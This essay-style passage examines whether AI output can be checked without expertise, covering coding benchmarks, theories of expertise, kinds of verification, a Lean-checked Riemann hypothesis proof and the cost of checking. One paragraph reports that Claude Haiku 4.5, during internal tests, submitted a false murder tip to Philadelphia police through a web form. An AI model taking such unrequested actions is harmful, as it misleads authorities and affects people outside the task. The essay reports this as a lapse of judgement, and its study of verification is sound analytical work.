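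Most coding benchmarks state their requirements in detail. Cognition quotes a task from one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, that specifies how the program must handle unusual data and exactly how fast it must run. FrontierCode leaves more for the model to work out. A request might describe a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, and a thorough programmer would fix both. Other criteria concern the design of the code. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and other solutions receive a weighted score.

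When Cognition released the benchmark, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. GPT-6 Astra followed with 42.8%, and Kimi K3 came last of the eight models in the main comparison with 17.7%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. A change can clear every blocking criterion and still lose points on others, so these figures are not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge.

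Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by about 10 percentage points on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, and leads by about 28 on the new one. The new version applies stricter standards of thoroughness and design, so the wider gap suggests that some language models have better judgement than others. But the new tasks also require larger changes, with 89% more lines of code on average, so some of the gap may come from ordinary programming ability.

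People make the same kind of mistake. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project originally adopted. Cognition says its reviews often found subtle problems in the originals, and in one case an AI agent found a security flaw that the project's developers had missed.

FrontierCode measures foresight only indirectly. It checks a model's code against requirements that maintainers wrote in advance, so it tests whether the model predicts experts' objections. It doesn't track which changes cause trouble years later. If the maintainers' expectations are wrong, a model could lose points for correctly judging the consequences of a change.

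A case from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows poor foresight outside a benchmark. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on random web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions did not forbid submitting forms, that Anthropic saw no sign that the model meant to deceive anyone, and that the tip went to spam.

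Preventing this would not have required expert knowledge of policing. Almost any adult would see that sample text does not belong in a form on a page about a murder.

### Judgement and having something at stake

A common-sense version of Smith's requirement that judgement involve caring is that good judgement requires having something to lose. A doctor who chooses the wrong antibiotic may harm a patient, face the family and lose a licence, while a model that makes the same choice loses nothing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues find seven differences between people and models, including motivation and value.

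One reply is that having something at stake concerns accountability, not accuracy. If a person and a program made the same recommendation in each of 10,000 cases, patients who followed the program's advice would do exactly as well as those who followed the person's, even though only the person would be ashamed of a mistake and could lose a career over it. Having something at stake cannot make a recommendation more correct once the adviser has made it.

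The reply is right about those 10,000 cases, but having something at stake can affect which recommendation an adviser makes. People who will suffer from a mistake tend to check their work, and people who see the results of their decisions can learn from them. We also rely on a doctor's concern for patients in situations that no test has covered. A careful doctor who meets something unfamiliar will stop and ask a colleague. We can't assume that a model will do the same just because it has a good record on familiar cases, so we need to test for it. FrontierCode's criteria for thoroughness partly test for this, since they reward a model for looking beyond the line of code that the user complained about.

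Stakes can also make judgement worse. Doctors who fear lawsuits sometimes order tests their patients don't need, because a missed diagnosis is more likely to get them sued than an unnecessary scan. A penalty improves decisions only to the extent that it falls on bad ones. So having something at stake often helps people answer accurately, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an accurate answer.

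Caring about an outcome is also different from being accountable for it. A parent may care desperately about a sick child without being answerable for the prescription, and the consultant who is answerable for it may hardly care. Accountability depends on laws and institutions, so a more accurate model would still not hold a licence that could be taken away.

The remaining question is what the outcomes are worth, which $U$ represents in the formula for expected value. Collins and Thorne find it hard to see how computers could contribute to decisions about Covid lockdowns, because judgements vary with moral codes and social understanding. Part of a lockdown decision is prediction, such as how many people will obey the rules, and we can score a model's predictions against what happens. But the decision also requires a value judgement about how many weeks of school are worth giving up to prevent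 a given number of deaths, which neither an epidemiologist nor a model has any special authority to make.

This complicates premise 3, which treats knowledge of the field as what a checker needs. The people who thought of the goat were not experts in probability, and some of them got the probabilities wrong. They drew on an ordinary sense of what a hungry person wants. Seeing the danger of taking clarithromycin with simvastatin does require pharmacological knowledge, such as a cardiologist's, or a source that contains it. But choosing between a different antibiotic and a pause in the statin also depends on the patient's life, including whether they will remember to start the tablets again, which the patient is more likely to know than the cardiologist.

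## What makes someone an expert

According to Premise 3, only someone who knows the field can tell a sound answer from an unsound one. The number of people who can check a model's output therefore depends on what it takes to know a field. If it takes knowledge of many facts and some skill in using them, a pharmacist with a good database qualifies, and another model might too. Hardly anyone outside the profession qualifies if it takes years of practice among other practitioners.

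### Goldman's definition

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines expertise in terms of truth. An expert in a field has more true beliefs about it than the vast majority of people, fewer false ones, or both. The expert must also have a substantial body of true beliefs, because being better informed than other people isn't enough if they are all badly misinformed. Goldman admits that the threshold for "substantial" is vague. Finally, the expert must be able to use this knowledge to answer new questions correctly.

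Part of an expert's ability is knowing where to look. On Goldman's account, an expert may answer a question by consulting an outside data bank, so a pharmacist who looks up "simvastatin" and "clarithromycin" in a database is still using expertise. A patient could find the same entry but would have less knowledge for interpreting it.

Goldman also separates a field's main questions, such as whether two drugs interact, from questions about the evidence and how leading researchers interpret it. Experts in the strong sense know a great deal about both. In a weaker sense, someone who knows the evidence and the debates thoroughly can be an expert even if most of their conclusions are wrong.

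In *What Do Experts Know?*, Fileva objects that a layperson could gain many true beliefs about cosmology from books without becoming an expert. Goldman's requirement that experts be able to answer new questions partly answers this objection, since a reader who has only memorised conclusions will get stuck when a question goes beyond the books. Fileva would add deeper understanding and the ability to form justified beliefs without relying entirely on another expert's word. A pathologist, for example, must be able to examine tissue for signs of disease. Unlike the philosopher Michael Croce, Fileva doesn't require experts to contribute to their field, because someone who teaches a subject well but never adds to it may still be an expert.

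If models have beliefs at all, a current model has more true beliefs about drugs or cosmology than almost anyone outside those fields, but it may also have more false ones. Most people have never heard of the enzyme CYP3A4, so they have no false beliefs about it, whereas a model will answer obscure questions about it and get some wrong.

Models handle new questions better in some fields than in others. In mathematics, they have proved conjectures that specialists could not. They did worse in a physics test described in *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told several models that LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves (ripples in spacetime), had observed a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling together, and asked them to write this up for a physics journal. Neutron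 stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models noticed this. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy system, because the frequency of its waves would be too low.

The models might have done better if the researchers had asked them whether the detection was possible. But an expert would have objected without being asked, as a cardiologist would if they saw clarithromycin prescribed to a patient taking simvastatin. So by Goldman's definition, a model can be an expert in some fields but not others.

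### Tacit knowledge

Goldman concentrates on experts' beliefs, but much of their knowledge shows only in what they do. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for instance, but can't explain how they recognise it. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. If expertise is largely tacit, a model trained on text may miss much of it.

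Some knowledge is tacit only until somebody works out how to explain it. Collins and Thorne give the example of the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs on sudden pulses of high-voltage current. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor connected to the top electrode. The capacitor was heavy and about the size of a car battery, so scientists who worked from the diagram put it on the bench, and their lasers failed. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its layout, with the capacitor hanging upside down in a frame just above the electrode, and their lasers had a chance of working.

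The difference was the length of the lead between the two parts. A longer lead has a higher inductance, $L$, which resists changes in current:

$$V = L\,\frac{dI}{dt}$$

At a given voltage $V$, the current $I$ rises more slowly when the inductance $L$ is higher, so a laser that needs a sudden pulse won't fire if $L$ is too high. Before this explanation became common knowledge, scientists could build a working laser without knowing it, as long as they copied the right people.

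Now that the explanation is in print, a model can learn it. Someone with a good grasp of electronics could also have worked it out from theory, and Collins and Thorne think the inventor of the upside-down mounting probably did. But they argue that new unwritten practices keep appearing as science advances, so the written record is always behind what scientists do in the laboratory.

Text can also record tacit knowledge that its writers never stated. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to work out how expert tutors think from 320 conversations in which a child made a mistake in a maths lesson. Each conversation came with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. For comparison, the researchers used a three-step method that an earlier team had drawn from interviews with four expert tutors.

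Cho and colleagues then gave people with no experience of tutoring maths one of these guides, or none, and had them reply to children's mistakes. Those without a guide scored about 0.84 points below the experts on a scale from 0 to 10. Those with the guide that GPT-4o had drawn from the conversations scored almost as well as the experts, and about half a point higher than those with the method from the interviews. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the conversations did no better than the interview method, so the advantage seems to have come from the record of what the experts did.

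The evidence has limits. GPT-4o scored the replies, although eight experienced tutors rated 40 of them as a check. The novices with its guide did better than those with the interview method mainly because their replies were more caring, and the guide included an explicit instruction to acknowledge the child's effort. The two groups' replies did not differ significantly in usefulness, and nobody measured what children learnt. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can sometimes put into words what experts do but leave out when they describe their own methods.

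Putting knowledge into words doesn't ensure that a reader can act on it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on biology tasks in a laboratory for eight weeks without human guidance. All could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from mid-2025. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The difference was not significant, although there were modest signs that the models helped.

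By then, leading models were already outperforming experts on written biology tests, so the result fits the idea that practical skill requires more than good text. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and people may learn more from newer models.

### The Dreyfus stages

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described how people build up tacit knowledge. They divided the process into five stages, which might look like this for a doctor learning to prescribe:

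1. **The novice** follows rules that take no experience to apply, such as "never combine simvastatin with clarithromycin".
2. **The advanced beginner** starts to recognise things that the rules don't define, such as how a patient with worsening pneumonia looks.
3. **The competent doctor** notices more than anyone could act on, so he or she chooses a goal and a plan, and feels responsible for the result.
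4. **The proficient doctor** sees at once what matters about a patient but still has to work out what to do.
5. **The expert** usually sees what to do as well, without deliberating.

The Dreyfus brothers were arguing against the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied rules engineers had collected from specialists. If experts no longer follow rules, a program built from rules cannot reproduce what they do. The argument has less force against neural networks, which learn patterns from examples.

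The stages also make expert review look less dependable than premise 4 suggests. An expert may feel that an answer is wrong without being able to say why, which makes the judgement hard for others to check. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that it can be trusted only where events follow regular patterns and people get enough feedback to learn them. A cardiologist who rarely hears what happened to patients after they went home may feel just as sure as one who regularly does.

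Some checks don't require the fifth stage. The novice's rule is enough to catch the error in the simvastatin case, and a database can apply that rule. The later stages matter more when no rule covers the problem, such as when a patient's age and failing kidneys make a standard dose too high.

### Talking a field's language

Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) describes a reply by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, who pointed to Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been almost totally disabled from birth, yet she spoke fluently. Harry Collins agreed that an individual does not need an ordinary body. A community's language depends on what its members do with their bodies, but one person can learn it through conversation alone. Collins still thought that computers could not be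 intelligent, because nobody could bring them up in a community.

This dispute helped produce a distinction between two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do a field's work and add to it. People with interactional expertise can talk about the work as practitioners do, without being able to do it. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, places this ability between formal knowledge and bodily skill. Peer reviewers and managers of technical projects depend on it when they judge work they could not have done themselves. Collins and Evans conjecture that someone with only interactional expertise could do as well as a practitioner in a test that uses only language.

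*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how Collins tested this on himself. He had spent years talking to gravitational wave physicists at their meetings and over meals, but he could not do their calculations or help build their detectors. A physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was from Collins. Seven could not tell which was his, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

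The organisers had banned mathematical questions and edited out obvious signs of style, so Collins showed only that he could talk about physics like a physicist. According to Collins, the physicist Alan Sokal was impressed by his skills but thought some more ambitious research in sociology would require more than that.

In 2015 Collins repeated the test with eight new questions and more people. Markers scored each answer from one to four without knowing who had written it, so the maximum total was 32.

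| Who answered | Marked by gravitational wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Other physicists and astronomers | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

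The gravitational wave physicists again rated Collins almost as highly as their own colleagues, and well above the astronomers and physicists in the same department, which suggests that expertise is narrow. An optics specialist and a particle physicist also marked the answers, and one of them gave every group nearly the same marks.

The table partly supports premise 3. Social scientists with no connection to the field gave everyone about the same marks, so they could not tell good answers from bad ones from the text alone, though someone checking a model can usually look things up as well. But Collins, who could not do the physics, ranked the other three groups in the same order as the physicists did. So did the social scientists who knew his work, though there were only two of them. A person can therefore recognise a sound answer in a field without being able to work in it.

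This kind of expertise goes out of date. One question was why engineers might build a detector underground. Collins thought the main reason was to escape the gravitational pull of moving air. Physicists had accepted that view ten years before, but had since become more concerned about tiny ripples in the ground. When Collins marked the others' answers, he thought the physicists were wrong. A doctor who has not kept up with the literature could likewise reject a model's correct answer.

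### Socialisation and the fringe paper

Collins argues more broadly that people become experts through socialisation. They join a community and absorb, mostly through conversation, what its members take for granted. On this view, a model could be trained on every physics paper and still lack something that physicists learn from one another.

Collins's main evidence is a study of how physicists decide what not to read. A physics professor wrote a paper arguing that detectors like LIGO's, which send laser light through vacuum pipes, could not find gravitational waves. Collins asked a small group of specialists whether they would follow it up. One admired how professionally it was written, but they all decided to ignore it.

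Collins drew eight reasons from their answers and his own knowledge of the field, and he and Thorne list them. Training had taught the physicists to direct their attention elsewhere. The style of the paper was subtly wrong. They had never heard of the journal or the author, or come across a similar article by him, and he had achieved little in science. The journal's authors tended to cite one another. The paper also looked like a typical attack on relativity, and physicists had stopped taking such attacks seriously.

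*Automating the Horae* (2016) discusses how the main preprint server in physics screens papers. It quotes a scientist who did not consider one author a crank but complained that the paper was "not speaking the language of modern mathematical physics". Joseph Weber had lost the trust of other physicists over his claims to have detected gravitational waves. In 1996 he published a paper with new evidence for his claims. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it. When Collins and others put the paper through the preprint server's automatic screening in 2015, it passed.

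*Relativistic Lighthouses* (2014) also accepts that physicists judge work partly by what they learn about their colleagues in person, and that outsiders are unlikely to do this well. But it suggests that physicists mostly use ordinary induction. If several competent teams get the same result from an experiment, physicists expect the next team to get it too.

Collins and Thorne call the reasons for ignoring the fringe paper almost entirely tacit, but several of them rest on facts anyone can look up. A model with a search tool could find out who the author was, what else he had published and who had cited it. Deciding how much each fact should count is harder. Collins and Thorne point out that their own paper cites Collins many times, so a simple limit on self-citation might exclude it. They also worry that a statistical filter would throw out every radical idea, whereas the physicists knew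 they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein.

In practice, models' verdicts often match those of physicists. Collins and colleagues asked an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 questions to which fringe papers give confident wrong answers. Some concerned the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force and that no accepted theory predicts. For example, the model rejected a supposed link between this constant and the geometry of packing objects together. Two physicists marked its full answers out of ten, and most marks were between 7 and 9.

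The researchers explain that a model that follows the majority will usually be right because mainstream science dominates writing on technical subjects. This is reasonable, but it means a model can get many of the benefits of socialisation without being socialised. Such a model should do worst on recent work that specialists have discussed but not yet written about, and a checker from outside their circle would have the same trouble.

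### Fields with fixed procedures

Collins makes an exception for what he calls hypernormal science, in which researchers no longer argue about assumptions or methods. *Hypernormal science and its significance* (Collins, Shrager and colleagues, 2023) describes how a field reaches this stage. Its members first agree on the basic concepts, then on the principles of experiment, then on the best apparatus. Specialists develop a shared language that lets them coordinate different skills. The field becomes hypernormal when they also share the skills, so that anyone can take over anyone else's job with little preparation. Companies can then do some of the work, then people with only brief instruction, and eventually machines.

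Parts of molecular biology have reached this point. Jeff Shrager, who co-wrote the paper, had trained in computer science and psychology. He studied biology from textbooks on the train to work, joined a laboratory, and took about a year to learn most of what he needed for a publishable experiment. The experiment helped identify a gene that protects certain microbes from damage in bright light. Critics objected that he had switched the lights on and off suddenly, when real dawns are gradual, but nobody doubted his measurements. Shrager learnt in a working laboratory, while the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues had no human guidance. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed, but it suggests that newcomers need other people even where the procedures are settled.

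Mathematics seems to fit the exception. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a valid step, and Lean can check their proofs. Collins and Thorne compare research in hypernormal fields to games with fixed rules, which machines can practise far more than people can. A defender of Collins could therefore say that Collins would have predicted the proofs of 2026.

But mathematics does not fit the rest of the description. Mathematicians cannot easily take over one another's jobs, and the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture needed specialists to explain it. According to Collins and Thorne, progress in hypernormal science depends on time and resources, not creativity. Yet years of human work on that conjecture had not produced the key step, so finding a proof is not hypernormal, though checking one may be.

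Collins and Thorne also write that any field in which computers contribute new knowledge must be close to hypernormal. If a machine's success is enough to show that a field is hypernormal, no success could count against their theory. The criteria in the 2023 paper don't include success by machines until the last stage, and by those criteria the results count against the claim that original work requires socialisation.

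They count less against his claim about deciding what deserves attention, because people had singled out the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture as important long before an AI system worked on it. The AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was correct, but Moshkovitz found the paper unreadable. In Collins's terms, the AI had contributed to the field without using the field's language well. He and Evans thought this impossible, since they assume that everyone with contributory expertise also has interactional expertise.

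## Kinds of verification and what each asks of the checker

People check answers in several ways, and some take far less knowledge of the field than others. Premise 3 instead describes checking as a single task that requires such knowledge. Verifying an answer means establishing by some check that it is correct and fit for its use, and many checks establish only part of that.

### Five ways to check an answer

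| Kind of check | What the checker must know | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a source | Which claim to look up and which source to trust | Anything the source leaves out, and anything the checker doesn't think to look up |
| Redoing the work | How to do the work | Mistakes that both attempts share |
| Testing the result | What a correct result would do | Cases outside the tests, and faults in the tests |
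| Checking a formal proof by computer | Whether the formal statement says what people mean | Everything outside the statement |
| Judging overall soundness | The field, and usually the particular case | Whatever the judge overlooks or wrongly believes |

In the simvastatin example, the patient can look this up in the leaflet, which names clarithromycin. The check takes a minute and requires only the ability to read. The pharmacist who types both drug names into a database does the same kind of check with a better source.

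The cardiologist can redo the work by choosing an antibiotic before reading the model's suggestion, then comparing the two. If the cardiologist and the model both learnt from the same outdated guideline, they will agree and both be wrong. Testing the result would mean giving the patient both drugs and watching for muscle damage, which is the harm the check is meant to prevent. Nobody can formally prove that a treatment is safe. A program could prove that a prescription breaks none of the rules in a database, but the rules might be wrong or incomplete.

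Looking things up works less well if the model's reply only recommends clarithromycin for pneumonia. The reply doesn't mention simvastatin, so a patient who takes it will find every claim in the reply correct and still miss the interaction between the two drugs. To catch it, patients only need the habit of checking any new medicine against every medicine they already take. This requires no knowledge of pharmacology, but someone has to teach them to do it.

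Even then, the patient has only found the interaction. Choosing between the label's two ways to avoid it takes a judgement of overall soundness, as does deciding whether the patient needs an antibiotic at all.

### Lo's four types of answer

The right check also depends on the type of answer. In an article Business Standard ran in September 2026, Leo Lo, dean of libraries at the University of Virginia, sorts AI answers into four types.

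Factual answers make claims, such as the chemical symbol for gold, that a reader can compare with evidence. Lo advises readers to open the source an answer cites and not to treat the answer as proof. Interpretive answers, such as those about whether remote work raises productivity, draw a conclusion from evidence that could support others. Such an answer can be accurate in every statement and still omit studies that support a different conclusion, so Lo suggests asking the system for the strongest evidence for one.

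Constructive answers, such as a cover letter or a eulogy, have no single correct version. The reader judges them by their purpose, audience and voice. Strategic answers are advice on what to do. When Lo asked Google about taking a daily aspirin, the AI answer included a warning about the risks and an offer of more specific advice if Lo supplied age, cardiovascular history and bleeding risk. Lo recommends asking which personal details could change the advice.

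One reply can mix all four types in the same tone. The patient with pneumonia might read that clarithromycin treats the disease (factual) and that the evidence favours it over doxycycline (interpretive). The same reply might include advice to pause the statin (strategic) and a draft reminder to restart it (constructive).

Premise 3 is most convincing for interpretive answers, because it is hard to notice missing evidence without knowing what evidence exists. It is least convincing for constructive answers, since a daughter, for example, can tell better than a professional writer whether a eulogy sounds like her father. Checking a strategic answer takes both expert knowledge and personal knowledge. A doctor knows how aspirin causes bleeding, but the patient may be the only person who knows about last year's nosebleeds. Lo leaves the final decision to the person who has to live with the outcome.

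### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, mathematicians established that a proof settling the Riemann hypothesis was correct, although none of them had read it. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, $\zeta$, which assigns a complex number to every complex number except 1. The points where $\zeta$ equals zero govern how the prime numbers are spread out. It equals zero at $-2$, $-4$, $-6$ and so on, and Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of one half.

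Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code. A machine-generated draft in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge thought it would be unreadable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

A small program called the kernel checks a Lean proof. It accepts each step only if the step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier steps. Human readers tend to fill small gaps in an argument without noticing, but the kernel rejects a proof with any gap.

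The kernel leaves some things for people to confirm. Four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI, come from the blog post Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four:

1. **Is the formal statement right?** Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
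2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people had run it through Lean without errors.
3. **Does the code prove that statement, and not an easier one?** Two independent programs compared the theorem with the vetted statement and found them identical.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several independent checkers in different programming languages.

Sutherland (2026) also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Without this check, an author could "prove" the hypothesis by adding it as an axiom.

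Only the first question calls for a mathematician's judgement. The statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and in ordinary notation it says that for every complex number $s$,

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \neq 1,\quad s \neq -2(n+1) \text{ for } n = 0, 1, 2, \dots \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A mathematics student can compare this line with a textbook, although its meaning also depends on how Mathlib defines $\zeta$. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have written the statement to suit the proof.

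A formal statement can look right but contain a small error. Xena's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers with $n \geq 3$. Nobody could prove this version, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. An error that made a statement too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it.

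Other statements are much longer. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena says that, as of mid-November, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 theorems in October, but in around 38 cases the code leaves out the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

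Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that using Lean to check a language model's work isn't circular, because Lean's checker applies strict logical rules, while a language model relies on statistics. Lean has had bugs, but a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another that somebody else wrote in a different programming language. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

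Checking the proof didn't explain it, and Alpöge admitted to not being an expert yet in the parts that Claude had worked out. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements that it does not yet prove. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing is no reason to doubt the proof.

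The case is a clear exception to premise 3. Sutherland posted instructions for repeating the check on a computer with about 100 gigabytes of memory, and the fastest checker took less than four minutes on a powerful machine. Someone who had never heard of the zeta function could follow the instructions and confirm that the proof is valid. The method still depends on expertise, but experts supplied it beforehand, in the statement, the library and the kernels, and they needed to do so only once. When Luke Sernau and colleagues posted a version of about 76,000 lines five days later, its theorem statements were identical to the originals, so nobody had to vet them again.

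### When the tests are wrong

Software tests also let a computer do the checking, but they specify what people want much less exactly than a theorem does. SWE-bench Verified was long a standard measure of how well models program. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes it as 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a problem report and changes the code, and a set of tests is run to check whether the change works.

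In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks, ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and many of the answers still marked wrong may have been correct.

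The benchmark's successor, SWE-Bench Pro, had similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions for one broken task specified a single space, but a hidden test required two. Other tests were too shallow and passed incomplete solutions. The tests came from real projects, whose developers had written them to confirm one particular change, not to define every acceptable one.

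Experts did not fully agree on which tasks were faulty. In an OpenAI review, AI agents counted 200 faulty tasks, with a human researcher making the final decision. Five experienced developers counted 249, and the two reviews agreed in 74% of cases.

Mathematicians agree on a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis, although nobody has proved it. These benchmarks had no full description of what a correct program should do, so they relied on tests instead. Anyone can run a test, but knowing what it should accept takes expertise. When a program fails a test, a user who can't read code can't tell whether the program or the test is wrong.

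In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write tests for short programs, and found that the tests often checked for requirements that weren't in the instructions. As a partial remedy, they ran each set of tests on a solution they already knew to be correct, and discarded any set that rejected it. This cut the share of correct solutions rejected from between 58% and 92% to 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of the sets passed this check. A user who can't write tests could still use this method if they had one program known to work.

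### Why checking can be cheaper than producing

Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it, which makes Premise 3 less plausible. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 2,021,027 takes some work by hand, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 1,009 and 2,003 are a solution. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that for many important problems no method of finding a solution is nearly as fast as checking one.

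Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call this kind of gap computational and distinguish it from two others. An aesthetic gap exists when people can recognise great writing but not produce it. A factual gap is the difference between recall and recognition. A junior doctor prescribing clarithromycin may not think of its interaction with simvastatin, but may remember the lecture on CYP3A4 if someone asks whether the two drugs interact.

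Davidson and colleagues looked for the factual gap in language models by training eight small ones on invented facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari". During training they asked each model to name the cure and to say whether a proposed cure was right. The models consistently learnt to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, they also kept the ability to recognise it longer than the ability to produce it.

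The researchers then changed the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but when asked to verify an answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one. This is a reason not to rely only on asking a model whether a statement is true. If a drug's label changes and the model has learnt both versions, it might confirm whichever one the user proposes.

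Checking also saves less work when the error is an omission. A false statement is on the page for the checker to question, but to find an omission, the checker has to think of what should have been there, which can take as much work as writing the answer. Chen and colleagues planted both kinds of error in lists of correct answers, and the models that reviewed the lists noticed wrong additions six to seven times as often as omissions.

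Their main experiments did not let the models reason before answering, but reasoning helped in some of their other experiments. When a simple rule defined the list, such as "words with a double letter", GPT-5.1 made lists almost as well as it judged single words if it was allowed to reason first. Even without reasoning, models could turn such a rule into a program nearly perfectly.

The rule for checking drug interactions is to check every pair. A patient on eight medicines has $8 \times 7 / 2 = 28$ pairs, which are too many for most people to check from memory but easy to check with a database. The pharmacist doesn't need to suspect simvastatin in particular, as long as it is on the patient's list. No comparable rule covers everything else an answer might leave out, such as the possibility that the patient's pneumonia is viral and needs no antibiotic.

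### How many errors get through

Suppose a model gets a share $p$ of its answers wrong, and a check catches a share $d$ of the wrong answers without ever rejecting a right one. The error rate among the answers that pass is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + 1 - p}$$

If $p = 0.1$, 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A check that catches half of the errors leaves 50 wrong answers among the 950 that pass, or 5.3%. A check that catches 90% leaves 10 among 910, or 1.1%. A model that was wrong 1% of the time would do slightly better with no check. The next section covers how many errors experts catch in practice.

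A second check helps only if it catches errors the first one missed. If two independent checks each catch half of the errors, together they catch three quarters, and adding the second lowers the error rate from 5.3% to 2.7%. If the second check misses the same errors as the first, the rate stays at 5.3%. A second language model trained on much the same text may therefore add less than a drug database would, even if each catches the same share of errors on its own.

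Faulty tests like those in SWE-bench Verified break the assumption about right answers. If a check also rejects a share $f$ of the right answers, the error rate becomes

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

With $d$ and $f$ both at 0.5, the reviewer rejects half of all answers at random. This looks strict, but the result is 10%, the same as with no check.

The formula also doesn't show which errors survive. Suppose half of the 100 wrong answers contain a false statement and the other half leave out something vital. A check that catches 90% of the false statements but only 10% of the omissions still catches 50 errors overall, but 45 of the 50 it misses are omissions. Readers who trust the checked answers would then mostly face the kind of error that is hardest to notice.

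### The cost of checking

If checking takes scarce human time, people may not be able to check everything that AI can produce. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic theory of this problem by comparing the cost of automating a task, $c_A$, with the cost of having people verify the result, $c_H$. The cost of automation falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. They argue that the cost of verification cannot fall as fast, because human attention is limited and people may have to wait a long time to see how a decision turns out.

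They call the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap", and they expect it to widen. The two costs divide work into four zones:

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

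Catalini and colleagues note that the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. Longer tasks take longer to check, and competition then pushes companies to use the results unchecked.

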